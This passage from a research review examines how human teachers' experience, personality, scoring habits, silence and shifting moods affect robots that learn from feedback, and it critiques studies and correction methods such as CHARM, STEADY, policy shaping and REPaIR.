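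| Robot experience | 2 | Familiarity with robots in general and with robot arms |
| Education | 3 | Highest degree, and how close the person's field was to computer science or robotics |
| Teaching experience | 2 | Formal teaching roles and years of teaching |
| Teaching style | 8 | Classroom habits such as praising, caring and setting routines |
| Personality | 10 | The Big Five |

The Big Five personality model describes roughly how curious (openness), organised (conscientiousness), outgoing (extraversion), kind (agreeableness) and easily upset (neuroticism) a person is. A ten-question Big Five questionnaire has only two questions for each trait.

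The participants then watched a simulated robot arm try to fit a nut onto a peg and prepare coffee. They saw three attempts at each task, by versions of the robot with little, moderate and extensive training. Every 30 actions, the robot paused for a rating from −2 (very dissatisfied) to +2 (very satisfied). If none came within five seconds, it carried on. Fang and colleagues analysed 4,655 ratings, or about 101 per person.

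The study compared each rating with a reward that a program calculated from expert demonstrations of the task. The correlation between reward and rating was 0.563, so the reward accounts for about 32% of the variation in ratings. The rest could come from differences between people, changes within one person, chance, or anything in the robot's behaviour that the reward doesn't capture.

Fang and colleagues also calculated each person's accuracy, meaning how often the rating and the reward agreed on whether the behaviour was good, bad or neutral. Accuracy averaged 52%, and the highest was 74.5%. It correlated with robot experience at 0.25 and with relevant education at 0.16. People with more experience or a more relevant education also gave ratings slightly closer in size to the reward. The distance between rating and reward correlated with experience at −0.24 and with education at −0.12.

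Fang and colleagues describe robot experience and education as the factors most closely related to feedback, which means personality was less closely related than either. A single correlation for personality would be hard to interpret. If agreeable people rated a clumsy robot too generously and neurotic people rated it too harshly, combining the traits could hide both effects.

### How much 46 people can show

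If robot experience made no difference to accuracy, a sample of 46 people would produce a correlation of 0.25 or more, in either direction, about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09). The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.5. For education, p is about 0.29. Six variables were tested, and if none were related to accuracy or to each other, the probability that at least one would reach 0.25 by chance is about 45%.

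In a sample of 46 people, about half of all correlations between unrelated variables are larger than 0.1 in one direction or the other. Fang and colleagues consider any correlation above 0.1 notable because the reward itself correlates with ratings at only 0.563. But the 0.563 measures how closely thousands of ratings follow the reward, whereas the correlation for robot experience measures differences between the 46 people.

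The study can't rule out real effects either. A study of 46 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.4. It would need about 194 people to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

Accuracy is measured against a reward that comes from experts' demonstrations, and people who have worked with robot arms may share the experts' idea of a good movement. A passer-by who is satisfied as long as the coffee gets made could score low on accuracy without making a mistake.

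None of the six subjects correlated noticeably with how long people took to answer. Most answers came about one second after the prompt. But the robot had stopped and a blinking message prompted people for a rating, so they didn't have to decide when to respond. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that delays may differ when the robot keeps moving. The result therefore doesn't show that it is safe to use the same reaction time for everyone in a method like TAMER.

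### Predicting a rating or identifying a person

The paper's strongest claim is about predicting ratings. Fang and colleagues trained one neural network to do this from the reward alone and another to do it from the reward and the questionnaire answers.

| Correct predictions | Random guessing | Reward only | Reward and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 20% | 32.59% | 55.83% |
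| Positive or negative | 50% | 79.35% | 87.03% |

The gains were large and statistically significant (p < 0.001), although the individual correlations were weak. Fang and colleagues suggest that the characteristics may affect feedback jointly or nonlinearly.

A simpler explanation is that the network could use the questionnaire answers to identify whose rating it was predicting. Two people are unlikely to give the same 28 answers, so the answers identify a person almost as well as a name would. The researchers repeatedly split the 4,655 ratings at random, using 90% for training and 10% for testing. On average, each person would therefore have about 91 ratings in the training data and about 10 in the test data.

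Suppose five teachers each have a different favourite among five buttons. Each presses her favourite 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time. Across the group, every button is equally common, so a network with no information about who is rating can be right at most 20% of the time. A network that can identify the teacher can predict her favourite button and be right 60% of the time. A questionnaire containing only shoe size would allow the same accuracy, provided no two teachers wore the same size.

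In a fair test, researchers would train the network on 41 participants, test it on the other five, and repeat this with different groups until everyone had been in a test group. The network would have to predict the ratings of someone it had no ratings from, using only what her answers have in common with other people's. A robot with a new teacher has the same problem. Once it has 91 of her ratings, it can learn her scoring habits from those and doesn't need to ask about her personality.

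Another check would be to swap the questionnaires, so that each person's ratings always appear with someone else's answers. If the network still reached about 56%, the content of the answers wouldn't matter. Fang and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers can run both tests.

If the network was identifying people, the gain would still be useful evidence that people differ in how they rate. But the gain might partly reflect differences in what they saw, because the researchers chose each person's six attempts at random and gave the network only the total reward for each stretch of behaviour. If one person watched an arm that kept dropping the nut, and the reward didn't fully capture this, her low ratings would look like a habit of rating strictly.

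### Identical mistakes in a card game

In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by showing everyone the same mistakes. Thirty-six people, most of them students, scored a robot as it played the card game Set.

Each card in Set has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are either all the same or all different. For example, cards with one, two and three red striped ovals form a set. If one of those cards were green, they would not, because two would be red and one green.

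The robot had to find the only set among 12 cards. Georgiou and colleagues described each choice of three cards by how many of them belonged to the correct set and how many of the four features followed the rule. These two numbers can differ widely, since a choice can contain two correct cards but break the rule on every feature, or contain no correct cards but follow the rule on three features.

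For each of eight boards, the participant first had a minute to find the set herself and then saw the solution. Next, the robot pointed to three cards at a time on the same board until it found the set, and she scored each choice from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). The researchers had planned every choice, so each participant scored the same 26 mistakes and eight successes. They told participants that the robot would learn from the scores later, but not during the session.

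On one board, the robot gained a correct card with each attempt, but its choices followed the rule on fewer and fewer features until it found the set. Suppose that one teacher gives 1 point plus 3 for every correct card, and another gives 1 point plus 2.25 for every feature that follows the rule. Rounded to whole numbers, their scores would be:

| Attempt | Correct cards | Features that follow the rule | Teacher who counts cards | Teacher who counts features |
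|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

One teacher gives the third attempt a 7, and the other gives it a 3. The first sees a robot that is steadily improving, while the second sees one that is getting worse until it suddenly succeeds. Yet both want the same result and score consistently.

The two teachers are invented, but real participants differed in the same way. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's scores, with one weight for correct cards and another for features. The weight for features alone was statistically significant for seven people, the weight for correct cards alone for nine, and both weights for the other 20. In interviews afterwards, people explained their scores in ways that matched these results.

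The formulas accounted for 84% of the variation in a person's scores on average, but much of that may reflect the gap between successes, which nearly everyone scored 10, and mistakes, which averaged 4.2. The fits appear to include both, and separating successes from mistakes already accounts for about 57% of the variation in the pooled scores. Some of the 16 people who seemed to use only one measure may have given the other a little weight, because a weight that isn't significant isn't necessarily zero.

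The formulas also leave out the order of the attempts. On most boards, later mistakes had more correct cards, more features that followed the rule, or both. A teacher who gave more points for each new attempt, perhaps to reward progress, could therefore seem to be counting cards or features. Adding the attempt number to the formulas would show how much this happened and help separate a person's lasting habits from policy-dependent feedback, which changes as the robot seems to improve.

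### When consistent scores teach badly

Georgiou and colleagues next tested whether these habits affect learning. They used each person's formula as a simulated teacher, because training a network on this task takes far more scores than a person could give. Each of the 36 simulated teachers scored choices on 10 million boards, each reduced to eight cards. A separate neural network learned to predict each teacher's scores from the cards. The researchers then checked, on 1,000 new boards, whether the choice with the highest predicted score was the correct set.

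The networks found the set on 62.9% of the boards on average, with a range of 3.2% to 100%. Random guessing would succeed on about 1.8%, since there are 56 ways to choose three cards from eight. The standard deviation was 41 percentage points, close to the largest possible with that average, so most networks must have learned either nearly all of the task or very little of it.

The simulated teachers scored without noise, so inconsistency can't explain the failures. A likely reason is that some scores are harder to work out from the cards. Whether three cards follow the rule depends only on those three, but counting how many of them are correct requires finding the solution, which means examining the whole board. A robot might learn more easily from the teacher who counts features, even though the other teacher's scores are just as sensible.

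The size of the gap depends on the learner. A different network, or one that trained for longer, might learn from scores that this one could not. Chance in training could also explain some of the differences between networks. Georgiou and colleagues acknowledge that the details of Set may not carry over to other tasks, but their broader point probably does, because many tasks allow more than one reasonable way to give partial credit, such as when a robot delivers a full cup but puts it too near the table's edge.

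### Whether experience makes a better teacher

Teachers who knew more about machine learning (p = 0.13) or artificial intelligence (p = 0.25), or who had played Set before (p = 0.27), didn't produce reliably better or worse networks. Georgiou and colleagues warn developers not to assume that people who understand the task or the technology will teach more effectively.

This is good advice, but the results don't show that experience makes no difference. Only 12 people said they knew machine learning well or fairly well. The test statistic implies that if each of their networks were compared with each of the other 24, one group's network would do better in about 65% of the comparisons. A study this small could miss a difference of that size, even though it could matter in practice. Still, the correlations in CHARM were also weak, and Mountain Car teachers without a computer science background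 did as well as those with one. Taken together, the results suggest that technical experience is a poor guide to how well someone will teach.

How hard people found the game didn't noticeably affect how they scored the robot either. They failed to find the set within a minute on 173 of the 288 boards, and they rated boards that took them longer as harder. But the correlation between how hard a person found a board and how she scored the robot on it was only 0.01. People who had just failed were apparently no more forgiving when the robot failed too. However, the analysis pooled everyone's scores, so leniency in some people and strictness in others could have cancelled out. Participants had also seen the solution before they scored the robot, which may have made its mistakes look more obvious.

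There is little evidence on demographic differences. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), 58 people taught a simulated arm three reaching tasks, dividing a limited budget between demonstrations and evaluative feedback. They tended to give evaluations earlier than demonstrations, and gender may have influenced how they taught, but the paper presents its results as preliminary. Because the study looked at which kind of teaching people chose, even a firm gender difference would be weak evidence on whether women and men would score the same behaviour differently.

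Fang and colleagues thought that age, gender and cultural background were very likely to influence feedback, but left them out so their results wouldn't contribute to discrimination. This means they can't tell whether robot experience itself matters. If most of the people with robot experience were young men, for example, the correlation could reflect age or gender.

### Teachers who say nothing

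In the card game, people had to score every attempt, but most robots let the teacher stay silent. Her silence means disapproval if her habit is to praise good actions and ignore bad ones, and satisfaction if she only complains.

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), people trained a virtual dog to chase away rats. Every two seconds, a rat approached from one of 12 points around the screen and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. The teacher could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues classified each training session by whether the teacher scored more than half of the correct actions and whether they scored more than half of the incorrect ones.

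| Habit | Scores most correct actions | Scores most incorrect actions | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Paid online workers (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Yes | Yes | 41% | 86% |
| Reward-focused | Yes | No | 55% | 11% |
| Punishment-focused | No | Yes | 3% | 1% |
| Inactive | No | No | 1% | 2% |

Many of the volunteers used silence to mean disapproval, but people rarely used it to mean approval. The volunteers and the paid workers differed in ways that could explain the gap between them. The researchers recruited some of the volunteers from online dog-training communities, where people commonly train with rewards alone. The paid workers got a bonus if the dog learned at least 90% of the task, which gave them a reason to correct every mistake. The figures for paid workers also leave out sessions in which the dog learned less than half of the task.

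In the first of two volunteer studies, there was a statistically significant relationship between having more dog-training experience and being reward-focused. The relationship was less clear in the second study, which had only four people without such experience. This is better evidence for an effect of background than anything in CHARM, although dog trainers may differ from computer science students in many other ways.

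The agent's appearance made no reliable difference to the mix of habits people used, which was much the same for a robot as for a dog, and for an arrow as for a snake. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry. Sympathy for the dog would produce such a difference, but this one wasn't statistically significant either.

Scoring habits were fairly stable. In one study, Loftin and colleagues found the same habit in the first and second halves of 85% of sessions. In 7%, people switched from reward-focused to balanced, perhaps because mistakes had become rare enough to seem worth giving feedback on. The categories are broad, however, so a teacher who went from scoring 95% of correct actions to scoring 55% would count as unchanged.

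Loftin and colleagues use probability to work out what a silence means. Suppose an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the teacher misjudges 5% of actions. This rate is close to what the researchers observed, since 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit scores were wrong, and 3.4% in one of the paid studies. A reward-focused teacher might stay silent after 10% of the actions she thinks are right and 90% of those she thinks are wrong. The probability of silence is then:

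after a correct action: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14

after an incorrect action: 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

If a reward-focused teacher says nothing, the probability that the action was right falls from 50% to 14%. If a punishment-focused teacher with the opposite habit says nothing, it rises to 86%. For a balanced teacher who is silent 10% of the time after right and wrong actions alike, it stays at 50%.

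TAMER and COACH do not update their estimates when the teacher is silent, which suits only the balanced teacher. A reward-focused teacher criticizes mostly by staying silent, so they miss most of her criticism, and treating her silence as approval would be worse. In the second volunteer study, a learner that inferred each teacher's habit from her earlier scores needed fewer steps to learn the whole task than one that ignored silence.

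### Personality and ratings at work

The best evidence on personality comes from studies of managers and employees who rate other people's work. A 2015 meta-analysis by Harari, Rudolph and Laginess examined how raters' Big Five traits relate to the performance ratings they give. According to *Personality and rater bias* (Diaz, 2024), the five traits together accounted for 6% to 22% of the variation in ratings, which corresponds to a combined correlation of about 0.24 to 0.47.

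A university announcement in Lab Manager (2014) summarises the results for each trait. Agreeable supervisors gave higher ratings, and agreeableness had the most influence. Extraverted supervisors also gave higher ratings, but the effect was smaller. Supervisors with low emotional stability (high neuroticism) gave the lowest ratings. Conscientiousness and openness had no effect. Personality mattered much less when supervisors had to justify their ratings.

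Agreeable managers may give higher ratings because they get better work out of people, although the announcement treats those ratings as unjustified. Comparing different raters' scores for the same person avoids this problem. *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings* (Cheng, Hui and Cascio, 2017) did this with 72 employees of a Hong Kong estate agency, who rated from 1 to 5 how often their colleagues showed good customer service. A rater's leniency was how far her ratings were above the average that other people gave the same colleagues.

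Leniency correlated with extraversion at 0.31, and with agreeableness and conscientiousness at 0.24 each. These effects are small in practice. A rater one standard deviation more extraverted than average gave ratings about 0.1 points higher.

The results also depended on the method of analysis. When Cheng and colleagues analysed all five traits together with gender and seniority, none of the traits reliably predicted leniency. In another analysis, which adjusted for the estimated performance of each colleague being rated, extraversion and conscientiousness mattered but agreeableness did not. The questionnaire measured agreeableness poorly, which may explain why its effect appeared in some analyses but not others. Raters of the same colleague sometimes hardly agreed, so their average rating was also an unreliable standard for judging leniency.

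People who rated their colleagues generously also tended to rate themselves generously (correlation 0.55). Adjusting for any one of the Big Five traits barely changed the correlation, so people may have a general habit of scoring high or low that personality tests mostly don't measure. A robot could probably learn more about a new teacher by asking her to score a few standard clips than by asking whether she is outgoing.

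Leniency that depends on the quality of the work would affect a robot's learning more than leniency that raises every score equally. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agreeable people were especially lenient towards the weakest performers. Such a teacher might give a spilled cup −0.2 instead of −1 but still score a good placement +1. The robot would then underestimate how bad a spill is, and might accept too high a risk of one to finish sooner.

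It isn't clear how far these findings apply to robots. Some reasons for leniency at work, such as protecting a friendship or a colleague's chance of promotion, should disappear when the learner is a robot arm. Cheng and colleagues mention that Uber passengers reported giving higher ratings because they knew drivers with a low average could be removed from the platform. On the other hand, Sophie's teachers may have felt bad about criticising even a simulated robot. Personality also mattered most in the meta-analysis when raters didn't have to justify their scores, and a robot's teacher rarely has to.

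CHARM is the only robot experiment described so far that measured personality. Its two questions per trait and 46 people were too few to detect effects as small as those in the estate agency. The workplace research also concerns people's average ratings, so Lindner and El-Assady's guess that conscientious people evaluate robots differently could still be right if conscientiousness makes scores more consistent without raising or lowering them. Researchers could test this by having people score the same clips twice and checking whether conscientious people's scores change less.

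## What shifting feedback does to learning and how methods respond

Suppose a robot arm can set down a cup in two ways, A and B, and its teacher thinks A deserves a score of 0 and B a score of 1. In the first session she is in a good mood and adds 1 to every score. In the second she is in a bad mood and subtracts 1. The arm tries A nine times and B once in the first session, then A once and B nine times in the second.

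| | Good session | Bad session | Average of all ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for A | 1 (nine times) | −1 (once) | 0.8 |
| Score for B | 2 (once) | 0 (nine times) | 0.2 |
| Session mean | 1.1 | −0.1 | |
| A minus the session mean | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.18 |
| B minus the session mean | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The arm learns that A is better, even though the teacher scored B higher in both sessions. This can happen systematically, because a teacher may be tired by the time the arm discovers B.

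Subtracting each session's mean gives B the higher score again, but the gap is 0.36 instead of 1. The arm mostly used the better action in the bad session, which raised that session's mean, so subtracting it removes some of B's real advantage along with the effect of mood. If each action has a share p of its tries in one session and the rest in the other, as here, the gap shrinks to 4p(1 − p) of its true size. The gap keeps its full size with an even split and disappears if the arm never tries both actions in the same session.

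Comparing A and B within each session gives 2 − 1 = 1 and 0 − (−1) = 1, which recovers the full gap. The size of the gap matters if B has a drawback, such as taking longer. If the delay subtracts 0.5 points from B's value, an arm that estimates the gap at 0.36 will wrongly stick with A.

However, each of these comparisons depends on a single score for one of the actions. If scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the arm will still rank A higher about 9% of the time. Trying each action five times in each session would cut this to about 1%. A robot can therefore guard against shifting feedback with a few extra trials, by continuing to try alternatives in every session.

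Asking the teacher which of two placements is better also removes the effect of a mood that would shift both scores equally. But in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, people found comparisons more demanding, discouraging and frustrating than ratings, so comparisons might make a bad mood worse.

### When these repairs fail

Both repairs rely on mood adding the same amount to every score. Suppose instead that a good mood doubles the differences between scores and a bad mood halves them. B is 1 point better than A, and a third action, C, is 1.5 points better than A. The arm compares A with B in the good session and measures a difference of 2. It compares A with C in the bad session and measures 0.75, so it wrongly ranks B above C. Dividing each session's scores by their spread can undo this scaling, but only if the arm's behaviour varied about as much in both sessions.

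Scores can also reach the end of the scale. If the highest possible score is +1, the teacher has to give both actions +1 in the good session. The within-session comparison then gives a difference of 0 in that session and 1 in the other, which averages 0.5. Subtracting the session means leaves a gap of only 0.18. If every session were good, the scores would not show which action she preferred.

The hardest case is a real change of preference. Suppose the teacher buys taller glasses between the sessions and now thinks the arm moves too fast, so she lowers every score. From the scores alone, the robot can't distinguish her new standard from a bad mood, and subtracting the session mean removes her criticism. If she instead switches from preferring B to preferring A, the within-session comparisons give +1 and −1, which average to zero, but the arm should discard the older scores.

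### Stabilising numeric scores

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how much people's scores shift when a robot's behaviour stays the same. They had 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk watch 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half gave it a number from 0 to 10. The researchers didn't tell participants that the second 100 clips were identical to the first 100. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand hadn't noticed the repetition.

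For 74 of the 90 people, the average score changed by more than 5% of the scale between the two halves, rising for 48 and falling for 26. Yu and colleagues suggest that people expected the robot to do well at such a simple task, though this would explain high scores better than rising ones. Any careless clicking can't easily explain so many shifts, because random errors over 100 clips should mostly cancel out. The study didn't measure participants' moods.

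With two buttons, people gave the same clip the same answer 76% of the time. On the numeric scale, their two scores matched exactly 25% of the time and came within two points 78% of the time. Random answers would match about 50% of the time with the buttons and come within two points about 40% of the time on the scale, so by this measure the numeric scores were at least as consistent as the button answers.

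Yu and colleagues then developed STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), which turns one person's numbers into weighted good and bad labels:

1. It splits the first 20 scores at their average into a high group and a low group.
2. It tries each new score in both groups and keeps it in whichever leaves the two groups further apart.
3. If the score could plausibly belong to either group, it reduces the overlap by moving the lowest score in the high group to the low group, and vice versa.
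4. It labels the new score good or bad according to its group. The label gets more weight if the score is far from the other group and less if it lies between the two.

The researchers used each person's scores to train a separate TAMER model, then ran each model ten times on the physical robot. The total reward for a run could range from −50 to 14.

| Feedback used for training | Average reward below STEADY |
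|---|---|
| Good and bad buttons | 4.2 |
| Raw numbers, minus 5 | 5.1 |
| Numbers above 5 count as good, the rest as bad | 5.0 |
| Numbers above the average of a window of 20 scores count as good, the rest as bad | 6.1 |

STEADY did significantly better than all four. The method in the last row is the closest to subtracting a session mean, and it had the lowest average. One possible reason is that 20 clips covered little more than one attempt at the task. During a successful attempt, the average feedback is high, so some good movements fall below it and count as bad.

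STEADY would still choose the wrong action in the cup example. The 20 scores average 0.5, so A's nine good-mood scores go into the high group and B's nine bad-mood scores go into the low one. The method adjusts for how a person uses the scale but not for when she gave each score. Yu and colleagues leave changes over longer periods to future work.

### Estimating a teacher's reliability

Other methods assume that the teacher is sometimes wrong and try to limit the damage. In policy shaping, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced in 2013, the robot treats each score as a label for whether the action was right. It also has an estimate, C, of how often the labels are correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, then:

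probability that the action is right = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

After three "right" labels and one "wrong" one, Δ is 2. This gives a probability of 94% if C is 0.8, but only 60% if C is 0.55. The full method also assumes that each state has only one best action. The robot then multiplies the probabilities from the labels by its own estimates, which it learns from a programmed reward. According to *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), policy shaping generally outperforms methods that add human feedback to the reward, because it doesn't change the reward function.

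Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured improvement on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without a teacher and 1 is the maximum possible. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for the best alternative. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping did better in Frogger (0.22 compared with 0.09) but worse in Pac-Man (0.13 compared with 0.25).

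The designer has to set C in advance. Setting it to 0.55 when the teacher was right 80% of the time made her feedback almost useless. The formula also treats errors as independent, which is a more serious problem when feedback shifts. Suppose the teacher in the cup example presses "right" whenever she would give a score above 0.5. A gets nine "right" labels and one "wrong" label. With C at 0.8, the formula gives a probability of over 99.99% that A is right, because it treats nine labels given in one good mood as independent evidence.

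In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz present REPaIR, a method in which trust in the teacher's scores depends on the state and action. REPaIR checks the scores against a programmed reward that is assumed to be correct. For each combination of state, action and score, it stores the highest total reward from any attempt that included that combination. It then rescales the stored totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled total is the trust in a positive score, and 1 minus that total is the trust in a negative score. REPaIR keeps scores with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and discards the rest.

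Suppose the stored totals run from −20 to 90, and the best attempt that included a praised move earned 85. Trust in the praise is (85 + 20) / 110 = 0.95, so the robot keeps the praise. If the best attempt had earned only −17, trust would be 0.03, and with a lower threshold of 0.05 the robot would treat the praise as criticism.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR in a simulated sorting task, adding it to policy shaping and to two methods that combine TAMER with a programmed reward. They varied the proportion of states in which the feedback was correct across six levels, from none to all, and compared REPaIR with about ten fixed levels of trust. With policy shaping, REPaIR did at least as well as most of the fixed levels at all six proportions. With the other two methods, it did so at five of the six. The exception was when all the feedback was correct, where REPaIR sometimes harmed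 learning by setting trust in the teacher too low.

The method was also tested on a physical arm that had to grasp a cup, but the feedback came from a camera system that sometimes lost track of the cup. With five runs per method, the results did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). This test therefore provides little evidence about human teachers.

REPaIR could correct some errors caused by a teacher's mood, because it checks feedback against the programmed reward, which a bad mood doesn't change. But the same check can also reverse sensible feedback. For example, the reward might be +100 for a cup on the table, however close it is to the edge. If the teacher criticises a placement near the edge, the attempt still earns the highest possible total, so REPaIR gives her criticism a trust of 0 and turns it into praise.

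A similar problem arises when a robot has several teachers. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates each person's reliability as the feedback arrives and uses these estimates to combine their feedback. This makes sense if everyone is trying to report the same right answer and they differ only in skill. But if a nurse wants cups within a patient's reach and her colleagues want them in the middle of the table, she would look unreliable.

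### Correct advice and frequent advice

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, tested whether the frequency or the accuracy of advice matters more for learning. Their simulated robot had to wipe a table and move a cup out of the way. Its teacher, another program that had already learned the task, suggested actions instead of scoring them. The researchers varied how often the teacher gave advice, how often the advice was right (which they call consistency) and how often the robot followed it.

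How consistently the advice was right mattered more than how often it was given. When the advice was always right, the learner did much better than it did alone, even if it followed only a quarter of the suggestions. When the advice was right 95% of the time, the learner did nearly as well as with perfect advice, and at 80% it did about as well as it did alone. At 75%, the advice brought no significant improvement, and more frequent advice tended to make the results slightly worse.

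These thresholds probably depend on the task. When the robot is cleaning the table, one wrong action, such as picking up the sponge while already holding the cup, could end the attempt. Bad advice may also do more damage than a bad score, because the robot acts on advice immediately.

"Consistent" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Georgiou and colleagues built simulated teachers for the card game that were all perfectly consistent, yet some taught far better than others.

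The program that earned the most reward was a worse teacher than one with lower rewards but wider experience. The highest-reward program had learned one short route well but little about the rest of the task, so it couldn't give useful advice to a learner that strayed from the route.

### What simulated teachers leave out

A simulated teacher gives researchers thousands of scores and a known right answer, but it makes only the errors someone programmed. Griffith and colleagues' teacher made random mistakes, so with enough labels for the same action, the correct ones would eventually outnumber the wrong ones. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' teacher was always wrong in certain states, and repetition couldn't correct that. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports learning from feedback with up to 40% noise. That figure is hard to apply to people without knowing how their errors are distributed. If 40%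 of the labels for every action are wrong, the majority is still right, but if the same number of errors is concentrated on a few actions, most of the labels for those actions can be wrong.

*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) used a scripted teacher that made no mistakes and gave one score to each 300-step attempt. The learner matched or beat a comparison-based method that received more than three times as much feedback. But a person who scores whole attempts might let her mood influence every score.

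*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) tested how positive bias affects TAMER by varying the proportion of positive feedback in a simple grid world. When two-thirds of the feedback was positive, TAMER never scored above −18. The paper's remedy is to add negative feedback at random, which can break a reward loop but will also punish some correct actions. The paper also mentions a "potential trend" for people to praise a cuter robot more, but this is too tentative to outweigh Loftin and colleagues' experiments, which found no reliable effect of appearance.

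A simulated teacher with moods would be easy to build:

score = quality of the action + usual leniency + mood + noise

With each score, the mood could become 0.95 times its previous value plus a small random change, so half of a bad mood would wear off after about 14 scores. Researchers could also cap the scores, stretch the scale or make the mood worse after each failure. They could use data like Yu and colleagues' repeated clips to choose realistic values.

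### A separate model for each teacher

If the nurses want different things, the robot can learn what each one prefers. The simplest way is to use only a nurse's own scores when working for her. This removes the effect of some nurses scoring more strictly than others, but the robot has to start learning again with every new person.

A compromise is to start from the group's average and move towards the individual's own average as her scores come in:

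estimate = w × her average + (1 − w) × group average, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of times she has scored the action, and k is the random variation in one person's scores divided by the variation between people. Suppose k is 4, the group's average for a cup near the edge is +0.4, and a new nurse's average is −0.6. After four scores, the estimate is −0.1. If her average stays the same, the estimate reaches −0.5 after 36 scores.

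The robot could also group people with similar preferences, which needs fewer scores from each person but works badly for anyone who doesn't fit a group. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites another approach, distributional preference learning, which learns a range of possible values for each option instead of a single one. A wide range can be a sign that people disagree or that something the robot can't observe is influencing their answers.

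A personal model needs scores from several days. If a nurse teaches the robot only once, on a bad day, the model will treat her mood as part of her lasting preferences. The model also has to link each score to the person who gave it. Yu and colleagues think learners may be able to recognise teachers by their scoring patterns, since these differed significantly in 84% of pairs of people who used the numeric scale.

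No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested any of these corrections on a live robot taught by people whose moods or standards were changing. The card game study had real teachers and a real robot, but all the learning took place in simulation. Georgiou and colleagues point out that TAMER, COACH and REPaIR deal with the difference between human scores and programmed rewards, and that researchers have paid little attention to differences between teachers.

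### Measuring the teacher's feelings

A robot could try to measure mood directly, using a camera, a questionnaire or brain signals, but each measurement adds its own errors. In *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020), a robot learned what people's gestures meant from electrical activity in their brains. It received a reward of −0.25 when the system detected the signal that people tend to produce when they see an error, and +1 otherwise. The robot learned successfully with all but one person when it started with no prior knowledge, and with everyone when it had some. But the system sometimes misread a brain signal or a gesture, and how well brain signals can be read varies considerably between people.

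Even a fairly accurate mood detector would often be wrong when it reported a bad mood. Suppose a teacher is in a bad mood 20% of the time, and the detector is right 80% of the time whatever her mood. It correctly reports a bad mood in 16% of cases (0.2 × 0.8) and wrongly reports one in another 16% (0.8 × 0.2). Half of the scores the robot adjusts would then be ones she gave when she wasn't in a bad mood. If the robot adds 1 to each score to correct for a bad mood, a deserved −1 among them becomes 0.

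Even a correct reading of emotion can mislead a robot. If a robot blocks a nurse's way three times and she angrily presses "bad", a detector may be right that she is angry, but the robot caused the anger, and discounting her score would remove the feedback it needs. Discounting feedback because of personality could do more lasting damage, since a robot that has stored a nurse as easily upset might discount her complaints for as long as she works there, including a complaint that it nearly hit a patient.

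These records are also sensitive. An employer could use a log of nurses' moods to judge the nurses instead of the robot, and people who know a robot is watching their faces may give more guarded scores. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

A less intrusive option is to have the teacher score a few old clips of the robot at the start of each session. In the cup example, she would score them 1 point higher than usual in the good session and 1 point lower in the bad one. Subtracting that shift from her other scores would recover the true values of 0 and 1, even if the arm never tried both actions in the same session. If each score varied randomly by 1 point, the robot could estimate the shift to within about 0.3 points from ten clips, provided it already knew her usual scores for them.

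The old clips also help show whether low scores reflect the arm's performance or her mood. If she scores the clips as usual but marks down everything the arm does today, the problem is probably the arm. If she marks the clips down too, she may be in a bad mood or may have changed her mind about what she wants, and the robot should ask her which before adjusting anything.
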